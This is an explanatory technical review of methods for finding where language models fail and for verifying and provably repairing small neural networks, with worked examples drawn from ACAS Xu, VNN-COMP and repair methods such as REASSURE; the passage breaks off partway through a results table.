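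To check that the structure was real, Saban shuffled each model's results across tasks 1,000 times and recalculated the score for the same clusters. The average score fell to −0.085, and no shuffle matched the original score. This test is fairly easy to pass because the clusters came from the unshuffled data. A stricter test would form new clusters after every shuffle.

The data have two further problems. Twelve of the models had no results for the coding and instruction-following tasks, and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average. This makes the results for those tasks similar whether or not the failures have a common cause. The second problem is that 836 of the 1,253 tasks count as universal failures, and 809 of these come from two benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge) and MBPP (short Python programs). Leading models have done well on both for years, so faulty scoring may explain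 many of these failures.

The clusters are still useful for choosing which tasks to test. Saban left out one model at a time, built clusters from the others, and used a small sample of tasks to rank the missing model's weaknesses. With 50 tasks spread across the clusters, the estimated ranking correlated with the true one at 0.81, compared with 0.64 for tasks spread across benchmarks and 0.34 for random tasks. With 100 tasks, spreading them across benchmarks worked as well as spreading them across clusters.

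The same method scored much higher, 0.92, on 363 conversations with five models. However, five pass-or-fail results allow only 32 combinations, so many of the conversations gave the algorithm identical data. The largest cluster contained 162 conversations, mostly the longest ones, which all five models failed.

### Finding the rest of a known slice

Sometimes an engineer already suspects a pattern in a model's errors. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris would go south. The model may have made these errors because it associates cold places with the north. Finding more such errors by hand would take a long time, so Zhang and colleagues train a classifier to recognise members of the slice, the group of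 errors that share the pattern. They ask a person to label only the examples that will help the classifier most, usually those it is least sure about.

They tested this on online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, using hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. On several slices, training on 2–10% of the membership labels gave accuracy comparable to training on all of them. For a slice called "disagree", based on reactions to the comments, a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels. A simpler classifier learned slices such as "female" and "christian" from a few hundred labels but made little progress on "disagree" and "sad" with fewer than 1,000. People can disagree with a comment on any topic, so the comments in "disagree" tend to share less vocabulary than comments about a religion.

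Accuracy can overstate how well this kind of classifier works. If a fifth of the comments belonged to a slice, a program that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. The experiments also used slices that people had defined in advance, and tested whether the classifier could identify which comments belonged to a slice, not whether a model misjudged their toxicity. The method therefore helps to find the boundary of a suspected failure, but people must confirm separately that the failure exists.

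### Sorting errors by what went wrong

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sorts language models' wrong answers by type of error. Its method, ErrorMap, gives a language model judge the question, the wrong answer, and any reference answer or correct answers from other models. The judge lists the steps that a correct solution needs, checks each one, and writes a short label for the first major error. A language model then groups the labels into categories. The team applied ErrorMap to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and called the resulting 17 categories ErrorAtlas. The most common were errors in logical reasoning, missing required elements, and errors in computation.

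A question's topic was often a poor predictor of the kind of error a model made. On three benchmarks chosen for their difficult reasoning, about 44% of the errors were technical mistakes that had little to do with reasoning, such as miscounting or leaving out part of the answer. Training the model on harder logic problems would therefore miss nearly half of the failures.

About 95% of the errors fitted one of the categories. As a test of the labels, a second model had to choose between an error's assigned category and a random alternative, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the result shows that the categories are sensible. But a random alternative is often obviously wrong, so the result doesn't show that the categories identify the true cause.

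These categories are groups of answers, so they are not regions of the input space. The same question can lead to a computation error on one attempt and a correct answer on the next.

### Comparing two models word by word

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) gives two models the same text and compares the probability that each assigns to every word, so nobody has to decide which answers are wrong. It represents each word by a 768-number embedding that reflects the word's context, plus the two probabilities, which it scales up so that the embedding does not outweigh them. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each item with a few features from a large set, then learns 3,000 features from about 80 million words. The method keeps the features on which the models clearly differ, and a language model describes each one in words.

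The resulting regions are very specific. One is the word "were" in "if you were". The regions overlap because one word can have several features. Larger models were better at archaic spelling and dialect, but the smaller of two Llama 2 models was better at predicting tabs in stories. Tjuatja and Neubig found the most differences between models from different developers, even though those models performed almost the same on average.

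Some of these differences also appeared when the models wrote freely. Tjuatja and Neubig picked eight strings, such as tabs and commas, and predicted which of two models would use each one more often. Statistical tests supported six of the predictions.

Such a difference is not necessarily a failure, but the method is well suited to testing whether a fix has only local effects. An engineer could compare a model before and after the fix and look for changes in unrelated contexts. Tjuatja and Neubig made a similar comparison between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, which was worse on average but better on 17 of the 26 features they found.

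### Do errors cluster at all?

A clustering algorithm will return clusters even if errors are scattered, so rules that have to catch errors give better evidence of failure regions. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) sample a model's outputs, use a tool such as a compiler to find the invalid ones, and have a larger model write short Python functions that flag them. Each function, called a prefix filter, checks the output as the model produces it. If a filter fires, the system discards the attempt and tries again. Kim and colleagues keep only filters that rarely fire on the model's valid outputs.

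Twenty filters learned for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, caught 74.2% of its errors in writing a compiler language called MLIR. The best three caught 51.7%. One filter, which bans three operators that do not exist in MLIR, caught 35%. Qwen2.5-7B's errors were the most clustered of the five models tested on MLIR. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best three filters caught only 22%.

The method works poorly when a model makes few errors. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, produced valid TypeScript code 95% of the time. That left only 25 errors to learn from, and the resulting filters caught 4% of errors. Rare failures may still follow a pattern, but finding it takes many more samples.

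Blocking one kind of error can expose another. A small Qwen model made one syntax error in 260 of 500 TypeScript samples. The first round of filters cut that number to 7, but errors of a different type rose from 23 to 51. The model still improved overall, and further filters caught many of the new errors.

Results from stronger models are more mixed. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. Two language models labelled the mistakes and attributed 73% and 72% of them to visual perception. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. This cluster is large partly because 58% of the questions included an image. The figures imply that models were wrong roughly twice as often on questions with images as on those without. The team had also selected questions that made earlier models fail, so the proportions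 may differ in ordinary use.

Within that broad category, failures were hard to predict. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, which differed in details such as names or layout. Failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others, with a correlation between 0.09 and 0.20 for the top 12 models. When one of these models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one variant, but different models often failed on the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. Neither the question's topic nor the skill it tested explained why that variant was hard.

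The best models already answer most image questions correctly, so a fix applied to every question with an image would cover most of the errors but put far more correct answers at risk. The filter for non-existent operators puts no correct answers at risk, because every program it rejects is invalid.

### From past errors to the next one

A description of past errors can guide the collection of training data, but a gate needs information available while the model is in use.

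| Kind of region | What a system needs to place a new case | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that the same models fail | Graded answers from many models | After testing |
| Members of a named slice | The text and a trained classifier | Before the answer |
| Errors of one type | The wrong answer and a judge | After the failure |
| Contexts where two models differ | The text, including the word itself, and both models' probabilities | After the word is known |
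| Outputs that match a filter | The output so far | During the answer |

Similarity to known failures partly predicts which prompts will fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety-test prompts five times each on Qwen2.5-7B, then ranked the 4,923 that produced no unsafe answers by the risk predicted from their wording and meaning. When each of these prompts was run 150 more times, 790 produced at least one unsafe answer. The riskiest tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of those 790, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The ranking is still a poor way to decide where to apply a fix. A gate that fired on that tenth would miss three-quarters of the failing prompts, and 59% of the prompts it caught had produced no unsafe answer.

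A model's own hidden states may predict its failures better. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on these states to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would solve a maths or coding problem. Most AUROC scores were above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as the model reasoned for longer, although a more complex classifier recovered most of the loss. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make or correct a mistake after the prediction.

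The most promising targets are therefore narrow patterns that a program can check, in a system that does the same kind of work every day. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker et al., 2026) argues that failures in such a system form a small recurring list, whereas no finite set of fixes can cover every possible use. The paper assumes that the list is limited and does not measure it. Even a good list may not work for another model. Kim and colleagues' MLIR filters caught 69.4% of errors on average for the model they were derived from, but only 24.4% for other models.

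## Splitting the input space to prove where a network is safe

Testing only shows how a model behaves on the inputs someone tried. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has some property on every input in a set. It usually keeps splitting the set into smaller regions until it can determine whether the property holds throughout each one. For a small network with only a few input variables, this can produce a partition in which the verifier has a proof for most regions. This approach is far from working on large language models.

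### What a verifier proves

Suppose a small network turns a child's age and weight into a dose. The set might be every weight from 5 to 40 kg at every age from 1 to 12, and the property might be that the dose never exceeds the daily maximum. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, write such a problem as:

g(x, net(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X′

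Here X′ is a box, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each input, and net(x) is the network's output. The function g is negative when the output is undesirable. A counterexample is any input in the box for which g is negative. A verifier is sound if its proofs and counterexamples are always correct, and complete if it always finds one or the other in finite time.

The box contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier passes the whole box through the network at once. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and an upper bound on each quantity, one layer at a time. If the worst output value within these bounds satisfies the property, the property holds for every input in the box.

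These bounds are often loose, because interval arithmetic treats quantities as independent when they all depend on the same input. Suppose we want to prove that f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − x never exceeds 0.2 for x from 0 to 1, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term is at most 1 and −x is at most 0, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1, which is too high to prove the claim. The true maximum of f is 0, because the two terms never reach their maximums at the same x. A wider range of x allows more of these impossible combinations, so bounds over large sets tend to be looser.

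### Branch and bound

Branch and bound deals with loose bounds by splitting the input set into smaller regions. The verifier computes bounds for a region and sets the region aside if they prove the property. If it finds a counterexample, it stops, because the property is false. Otherwise it splits the region, usually in half, and repeats the process on each part. When no regions remain, it has proved the property for the whole set.

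| Range of x | Highest ReLU(2x − 1) | Highest −x | Upper bound on f | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Split at 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Split at 0.75 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Proved |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.25 | Split at 0.875 |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | Proved |
| 0.875 to 1 | 1 | −0.875 | 0.125 | Proved |

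The four proved regions cover the whole range and share only their endpoints. They differ in size because the verifier split only where the bound was too loose.

For a region from a to b above 0.5, the bound is (2b − 1) − a, while the true maximum is b − 1. The difference is b − a, the width of the region, so halving a region halves the error. Proving that f never exceeds 0.01 would therefore take seven halvings near x = 1. In fact, f never exceeds 0, but this method could never prove it, because the region ending at x = 1 always has some width, which keeps its bound above 0.

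### Splitting inputs or fixing units

A verifier can also split on the network's units. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls a unit unstable if the number it receives can be either positive or negative within the region. The verifier creates one subproblem in which the unit is on and passes that number through, and another in which it is off and outputs 0.

In the example, f(x) = −x when the unit is off and f(x) = x − 1 when it is on. Both are straight lines whose maximum is 0, so checking these two cases proves that f never exceeds 0. In a larger network, fixing every unstable unit as on or off leaves a single affine function, and the inputs that fit those choices lie in one linear region.

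Fixing a unit helps only if the verifier uses the information. Plain interval arithmetic still gives a bound of 0.5 when the unit is on, because it treats 2x − 1 and −x as independent. The leading verifiers keep track of how both terms depend on x by bounding each unstable ReLU with one straight line above and one below. In the example, the line above ReLU(2x − 1) on the range from 0 to 1 is x, which gives f(x) ≤ x − x = 0 without any splitting. In a network with hundreds of units, the gaps between the lines and the real ReLUs add up, so verifiers still have to split.

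Both kinds of splitting can produce too many cases to check. Halving every input dimension once gives 2 to the power of the number of dimensions, which is 32 regions for five inputs but about 10^236 for a small image of 784 pixels. When units are fixed instead, the number of combinations depends on the size of the network, and 300 unstable units allow about 10^90. Most of these combinations are impossible or quick to rule out, but verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small networks and ReLU units on larger ones.

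Much recent work tries to reduce the number of regions. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, discard parts of a region that are already known to be safe. They represent a set as a zonotope, a shape made by adding multiples of fixed vectors to a centre:

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q, with every β between −1 and 1

The same β values describe an input and the corresponding output, so a condition on the output becomes a condition on the input. In one example, the first output is 1 + ½β₁ − ½β₂ and is unsafe at 1.5 or more, so an unsafe input must have β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1. Only an eighth of the input square meets this condition, and the verifier can ignore the rest.

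On the aircraft networks described below, this refinement cut the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652. Each round of calculation took longer, but the time for the slowest check still fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. The verifier solved 99.5% of these checks with or without the refinement. On a set of sentence classifiers, the refinement raised the share of checks solved within the time limit from 80.8% to 89.2%.

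Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, record combinations of unit states that a verifier has already ruled out, so it needn't check them again. If the verifier proves that no input in a region can turn on two particular units and also produce a bad output, the same is true of every smaller region inside it. Reusing these proofs made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

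### ACAS Xu and what current verifiers reach

The standard test comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The test uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, that take five numbers describing the situation and choose one of five turn advisories. Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks, which give 186 checks. Early attempts at these checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

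In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), each tool had 116 seconds per check. Three tools settled all 186 checks, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, so most of the proofs depended on splitting or on better bounds.

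The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, also did well on much larger inputs:

| Networks checked | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
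| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The image results are consistent with the argument about dimensions because each check covers only a tiny set of inputs. For the vision transformers, each colour value can change by at most 1/255, a single brightness level, so a proof covers one photo and its near-copies. Even millions of these proofs would leave almost every possible photo uncovered.

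Covering the whole input space is realistic when a network has few inputs. One group of 12 checks tested whether controllers with two to six inputs satisfied a safety property throughout a bounded space of possible states. Three tools settled all 12, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

Verifiers can contain bugs. One tool, ACT, proved all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this test, had filtered out most cases with known counterexamples, so the test would rarely expose a false proof. ACT received penalties for ten answers on other tests. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty. Vibecheck, which came a close second, received none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

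Most of these checks cover a single decision, but an aircraft's next input depends on its previous action, so small errors in the bounds can grow at every step. Akinwande and colleagues verify the whole loop by linking copies of the controller and the equations of motion, one for each time step. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, can fix a unit in the controller or split the range of a state such as position, which tightens the bounds on the motion. The aim is to prove that the system reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states on the way. The proof covers a fixed number of steps and depends on the equations of motion being correct.

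### What the finished partition contains

A verifier that only has to check whether a property holds for every input can stop at the first counterexample. If it continues, it can divide the input space into regions it has proved safe, regions that contain a counterexample, and regions it has not settled. A region with a counterexample may be safe almost everywhere else, so the verifier can call the whole region unsafe only if its bounds show that every input in it violates the property.

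Some tools produce such maps. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, can construct the complete set of counterexamples for some networks. Boetius and colleagues describe FairSquare, which divides the inputs into boxes that do not overlap, and SpaceScanner, which uses shapes with flat sides. ProVe_SLR calculates exactly how much of the input space is unsafe, which is harder than finding one counterexample because the tool has to account for all of them.

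An engineer can use the map to decide where to change the network or restrict its actions. In verification-guided shielding, which Corsi and colleagues proposed in 2024, a protective controller acts only in regions that a verifier has not proved safe, and the original network acts alone everywhere else. Unlike the pharmacy's gate, this one never misses a violation of the verified property, though it can activate the controller unnecessarily. The controller still needs its own proof or test, because the map doesn't show how well it behaves.

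### From regions to a failure probability

The map also limits how often the network can fail, if we know how likely an input is to fall in each region during use. The probability of failure is at least the total probability of the regions proved unsafe throughout, and at most 1 minus the total probability of the regions proved safe. The gap between these limits is the total probability of the undecided regions.

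Take the same function f, but suppose that an output below −0.3 counts as a failure and that every x from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The function fails when x is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the true probability is 40%. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic on equal regions would find:

| Regions | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided | Limits on failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 12.5% to 62.5% |
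| 16 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 31.3% to 56.3% |
| 32 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 34.4% to 46.9% |

The undecided regions lie near 0.3 and 0.7, where the function changes between safe and unsafe. Their number stays the same while their width halves, so the gap halves too. With more inputs, the boundary is a surface, and the number of small regions needed to cover it grows quickly.

The upper limit is also the share of inputs on which a protective controller would have to act. With 16 regions, it would act on 56% of inputs, although only 40% need it. With 32 regions, the share falls to 47%.

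This is the weighted sum used for the chatbot, with the error rate set to 0 in safe regions, 1 in unsafe ones and an unknown value in the rest. Unlike the sampled estimates of Zhao and colleagues, these limits are certain to hold if the verifier is sound and the assumed probabilities match the inputs users send.

Boetius and colleagues calculate such limits with branch and bound, splitting undecided regions until the limits are close enough to answer the question. Their algorithm averaged 21 seconds on a set of ACAS Xu problems, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner. Their algorithm can also check fairness, for example by proving that a network approves disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as advantaged ones.

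### A proof covers only the property written down

An ACAS Xu network can pass every original check and still fail a new one, because the checks cover only some of its behavior. The 2026 competition added 50 checks of monotonicity, which means that an output moves in only one direction as an input increases, on networks of the ACAS Xu type. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. The people who proposed the checks may have chosen ones that fail, so this result doesn't show how often the networks misbehave.

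Many important requirements are hard to write as a property. An engineer can state that a dose must not exceed 60 mg per kilogram per day, but there is no agreed formula for "the answer should not mislead a worried parent."

A proof may also not hold exactly for the network as it runs, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while computers round them. Ladner and colleagues note that an input very close to the boundary of a property can be safe or unsafe depending on the software that runs the network.

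### How far this has got with language models

The sentence classifiers in the competition come closest to a verified gate for text. They decide whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human, or whether a message belongs to a class of medical queries. For each sentence, the researchers generated variants with changed letters, words or phrasing, converted them to embeddings of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing them. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

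Verification succeeded for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in a box may not correspond to any real sentence. A successful proof may not cover a new paraphrase, whose embedding could fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the small classifier, which has 128 hidden units, and takes the embeddings as given.

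Large language models are hard to verify partly because they use transformers, which contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found tighter bounds that settled many cases earlier methods could not, with a larger advantage in deeper networks. Memory is also a limit because, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), standard verification programs have to fit all the weights and bounds on one chip. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, they adapt methods from model training to spread the weights and bounds over several chips.

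*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes verified bounds for one block at a time in open models, including GPT-2 and the 1.2-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The median time was about 1.4 minutes per sample for each block. At that rate, the 12 blocks of GPT-2 would take about 17 minutes per sample. Separate bounds on the blocks also do not by themselves bound the model's final answer. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a transformer with a simpler machine that has a finite number of states and is easier to analyse. Its formal guarantees apply to a restricted type of transformer.

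*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives guarantees for much larger models by using branch and bound to split the possible responses to a single prompt, rather than the input space. The program starts with an empty response and uses the model to find the probability of every possible next token. It always extends the most probable unfinished response. When a response is complete, a fixed checker, such as a program that looks for insecure code, accepts or rejects it.

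Suppose that after some time the accepted responses to a prompt have a total probability of 70%, the rejected ones 12%, and the unresolved ones 18%. The probability of an acceptable response is then between 70% and 88%. If the developer requires at least 90%, BEAVER can already certify the prompt as risky.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier based on random samples did with the same budget. Certifying a prompt as safe is harder when answers are long. If the most likely token has a 95% probability at each of 100 steps, the most likely answer has a probability of only 0.6%, so BEAVER would have to accept a huge number of answers to reach a total probability of 90%. To show that the same prompt is risky, it needs to reject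 answers with a total probability of only 10%.

These guarantees do not extend to a region of prompts, or even to a paraphrase of the one tested. To estimate risk across many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues verify each prompt in a random sample. They found, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their chosen distribution were risky for every model and task. This statistical estimate does not prove anything about any particular prompt outside the sample.

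## Repairing a network inside one region with a guarantee

When a verifier finds a counterexample, retraining the network to correct it adjusts weights that every input shares, so fixing one answer can break others. For small networks, one can instead add a correction that acts in one region of the input space and prove that the network behaves as before almost everywhere else. These regions are usually tiny, so the correction may fix little beyond the reported input.

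### Linear regions

For a given set of active ReLU units, the network only multiplies by weights and adds, so it computes one affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Inputs that activate the same units share this function and form a linear region. The region's sides are flat because each unit switches on or off where such a function crosses 0.

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, use a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two ReLU units:

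y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

The units divide the square of possible inputs into four linear regions.

| Units that are on | Output | Highest output in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 | 1.5 |
| Second only | 2x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Both | 3x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 3 |

Suppose the output has to stay between 0 and 2. Only the region where both units are on breaks this rule.

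Larger networks have far more regions. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) reports that the expected number grows roughly as mⁿ for m units and n inputs. For an ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 units and five inputs, mⁿ is about 2.4 trillion, although the actual number of regions may be much lower.

### The repair problem

A specification names a set of inputs and the outputs that are acceptable for them. In pointwise repair, the set is a finite list, such as 100 misread digits. In polytope repair, which Fu and Li call area repair, it is one or more flat-sided shapes that contain infinitely many inputs. In both cases the task is to turn the network f into a new network f̂ that solves:

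minimise the largest |f̂(x) − f(x)| over all inputs, subject to f̂(x) being acceptable for every x in the specification

Many methods minimise the change in the weights instead, because it is easier to calculate, but a small change in weights may have a large effect on outputs. Fu and Li compared the two approaches on a digit classifier that gave preset answers to certain images as a watermark. Minimising the weight change removed 25 of these watermarks but cut accuracy on ordinary digits from 96.8% to 6.7%. Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, also removed them and left accuracy at 96.8%.

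### How REASSURE builds a patch

REASSURE starts from a reported failure, which in the example is the input (0.9, 0.9), where the network outputs 2.6. Both units are on, so the input lies in the part of the square where x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1 and 2x₁ ≥ x₂. In a larger network, every unit contributes one such inequality, and together the inequalities describe the linear region.

The program then looks for an affine patch p(x) that makes f(x) + p(x) acceptable throughout the region while keeping the largest |p(x)| as small as possible. An affine function reaches its highest and lowest values at the corners of a flat-sided region, so checking the corners is enough. This makes the search a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. A region with hundreds of inputs can have too many corners to list, so Fu and Li also derive an equivalent linear program that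 uses only the inequalities.

The patch in the paper's example is −½x₁ − ½x₂, which lowers the output at the corner (1, 1) from 3 to 2. No valid patch can have a smaller maximum change, because the output at that corner has to fall by at least 1. But the patch also pushes the output below the lower limit of 0 at another corner.

| Corner of the region | Original output | With −½x₁ − ½x₂ | With −x₁ − ⅓x₂ + ⅓ |
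|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |

The patch in the last column subtracts a third of the original output. It meets both limits, and its largest change is also 1. The mistake is only in the illustration, because the linear program includes both limits.

Adding the patch everywhere would change answers outside the region. At (0, 1), for instance, the paper's patch would lower a correct output from 1 to 0.5. REASSURE therefore builds a support network g, which outputs 1 inside the region and drops to 0 just outside it. For each side of the region, let s be the amount by which an input satisfies that side's inequality, with a negative s if the input violates it. The program computes:

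r(s) = ReLU(γs + 1) − ReLU(γs)

This equals 1 when s is at least 0, equals 0 when s is −1/γ or lower, and follows a straight line in between. For a region with k sides, the support network is:

g(x) = ReLU(sum of the k values of r − k + 1)

If an input satisfies every inequality, the sum is k and g is 1. If it violates any of them by 1/γ or more, the sum is at most k − 1 and g is 0.

Ideally, the program would now multiply p by g, but a ReLU network cannot multiply two varying numbers exactly. REASSURE gets a similar effect with a constant K that is at least as large as |p(x)| for any input:

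h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

Where g is 1, this simplifies to ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which is p. Where g is 0, both terms are 0. The repaired network is f + h.

### The strip around the region

Fu and Li describe the patch as "almost only active" on its region, because it also acts in a thin strip outside. In their example, γ is 10. The input (0.48, 1) violates 2x₁ ≥ x₂ by 0.04, so g is 0.6. With K = 1, the paper's patch lowers the output there from 1.48 to 1.14. The output does not change at (0.45, 1), which violates the inequality by 0.1. Setting γ to 100 would make the strip ten times narrower. Its width cannot be zero, because the output would then jump at the boundary.

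If γ is large enough, the theorem guarantees that outputs stay exactly the same in every linear region that does not touch the patched one. In regions that do touch it, outputs may change, as at (0.48, 1), but those that met the specification still meet it. The guarantee is therefore slightly weaker than full locality. Fu and Li prove that a suitable γ exists but leave how large it must be to future work.

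If two neighbouring faulty regions were patched separately, the patches would add up along their shared edge. To avoid this, REASSURE applies the first region's patch to both regions, then adds the difference between the two patches in the second region only.

### Decoupled networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method also guarantees the repair, but it doesn't confine it to one region. In an ordinary ReLU network, changing a weight both moves the boundaries of linear regions and alters the function inside them, which makes the effect hard to calculate. Their decoupled network separates these roles by using two copies of the original. The activation copy determines which units are on, and the value copy computes the output with those units. If only one layer of the value copy changes, the boundaries stay where they were and the output changes linearly:

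N′(x) = N(x) + JₓΔ

Here Δ is the list of weight changes, and Jₓ gives how much each change affects the output for input x. Requirements on the output therefore become linear inequalities in Δ, and a linear program can find the smallest Δ that satisfies them or prove that none exists for that layer. Polytope repair applies the same method to the corners of each linear region.

In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example, a network with one input outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair has to bring the first output to between −1 and −0.8 and the second to between −0.2 and 0. The smallest repair changes two weights and gives −0.8 and −0.2. It also changes the output at every other x between 0 and 2. The repair lowers the output just below x = 1 from about −1 to −1.6 and raises it just above x = 1 to about −0.47, so the repaired network has a jump at x = 1 that the original did not have.

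Sotoudeh and Thakur measure such damage as drawdown, the network's accuracy on unrelated inputs before the repair minus its accuracy afterwards. As with an unchanged error rate, a drawdown of zero does not mean that the network's outputs all stayed the same.

| Network | Parameters | Repaired inputs | Time | Drawdown (points) | Accuracy gain on similar inputs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, for photos | 727,626 | 752 misleading photos | 8 min 28 s | 5.3 | Not tested |
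| Digit classifier | 88,010 | 100 lines from a clean digit to a foggy one | 10 min 56 s | 2.4 | 42.9 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,350 | 10 flat slices of the input space | 21 s | 0 | 94.7 |

The SqueezeNet result is somewhat flattering because it comes from the layer that turned out to have the lowest drawdown. Fine-tuning on the same photos had a drawdown of 13 to 15 points. On foggy digits, fine-tuning with one group of settings gained 60 points in 1.6 seconds with a drawdown of only 3.2, and many engineers would prefer that. With other settings, the drawdown was 31.4. Neither group of settings guaranteed the right answer at every point along a line.

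The ACAS Xu slices are two-dimensional, while the network has five inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute linear regions only in one or two dimensions, so the proof covers only inputs on the slices. Even so, the repair corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other known failures and broke none of 5,466 correct answers.

Fu and Li compared the methods on HCAS, a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs and 125 units. The network should advise "strong right" when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, but it failed to in 87 linear regions. REASSURE repaired all 87 in 2.5 seconds and lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%. Repair with the decoupled network took 26 seconds and lowered accuracy to 85.6%. When Fu and Li repaired only 20 or 50 of the regions, REASSURE broke none of the 79 correct regions they had set aside, while the decoupled network broke 8% of them.

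This is the best case for a strictly local patch because the network is small, the requirement is precise, and a program can list every region that violates it. Even so, 87 patches add about 5,700 parameters, an average of 66 each, and the original network had only a little over half that total.

### When the failure is larger than the region

A failure such as misreading foggy digits covers an enormous number of linear regions, and a patch that changes nothing outside its own region cannot help with the others. Fu and Li's results show this even on ordinary digits. Repairing 100 misread images from a test set of 10,000 raised accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%, the gain one would expect from those 100 images alone.

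Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for the problem in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, using a digit classifier with six layers of 100 units and 15 types of image corruption, including fog. For each type, they repaired the network on 100 corrupted images and then tested it on others of the same type. They compared methods including APRNN, which changes the weights of later layers without adding a second copy of the network, and their own, ProRepair.

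| Method | Clean digits | Corrupted digits, all types | Foggy digits | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 96.3% | 75.3% | 23.2% | |
| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% | 23.2% | 1,921 s |
| Decoupled network | 93.8% | 76.7% | 30.0% | 5.1 s |
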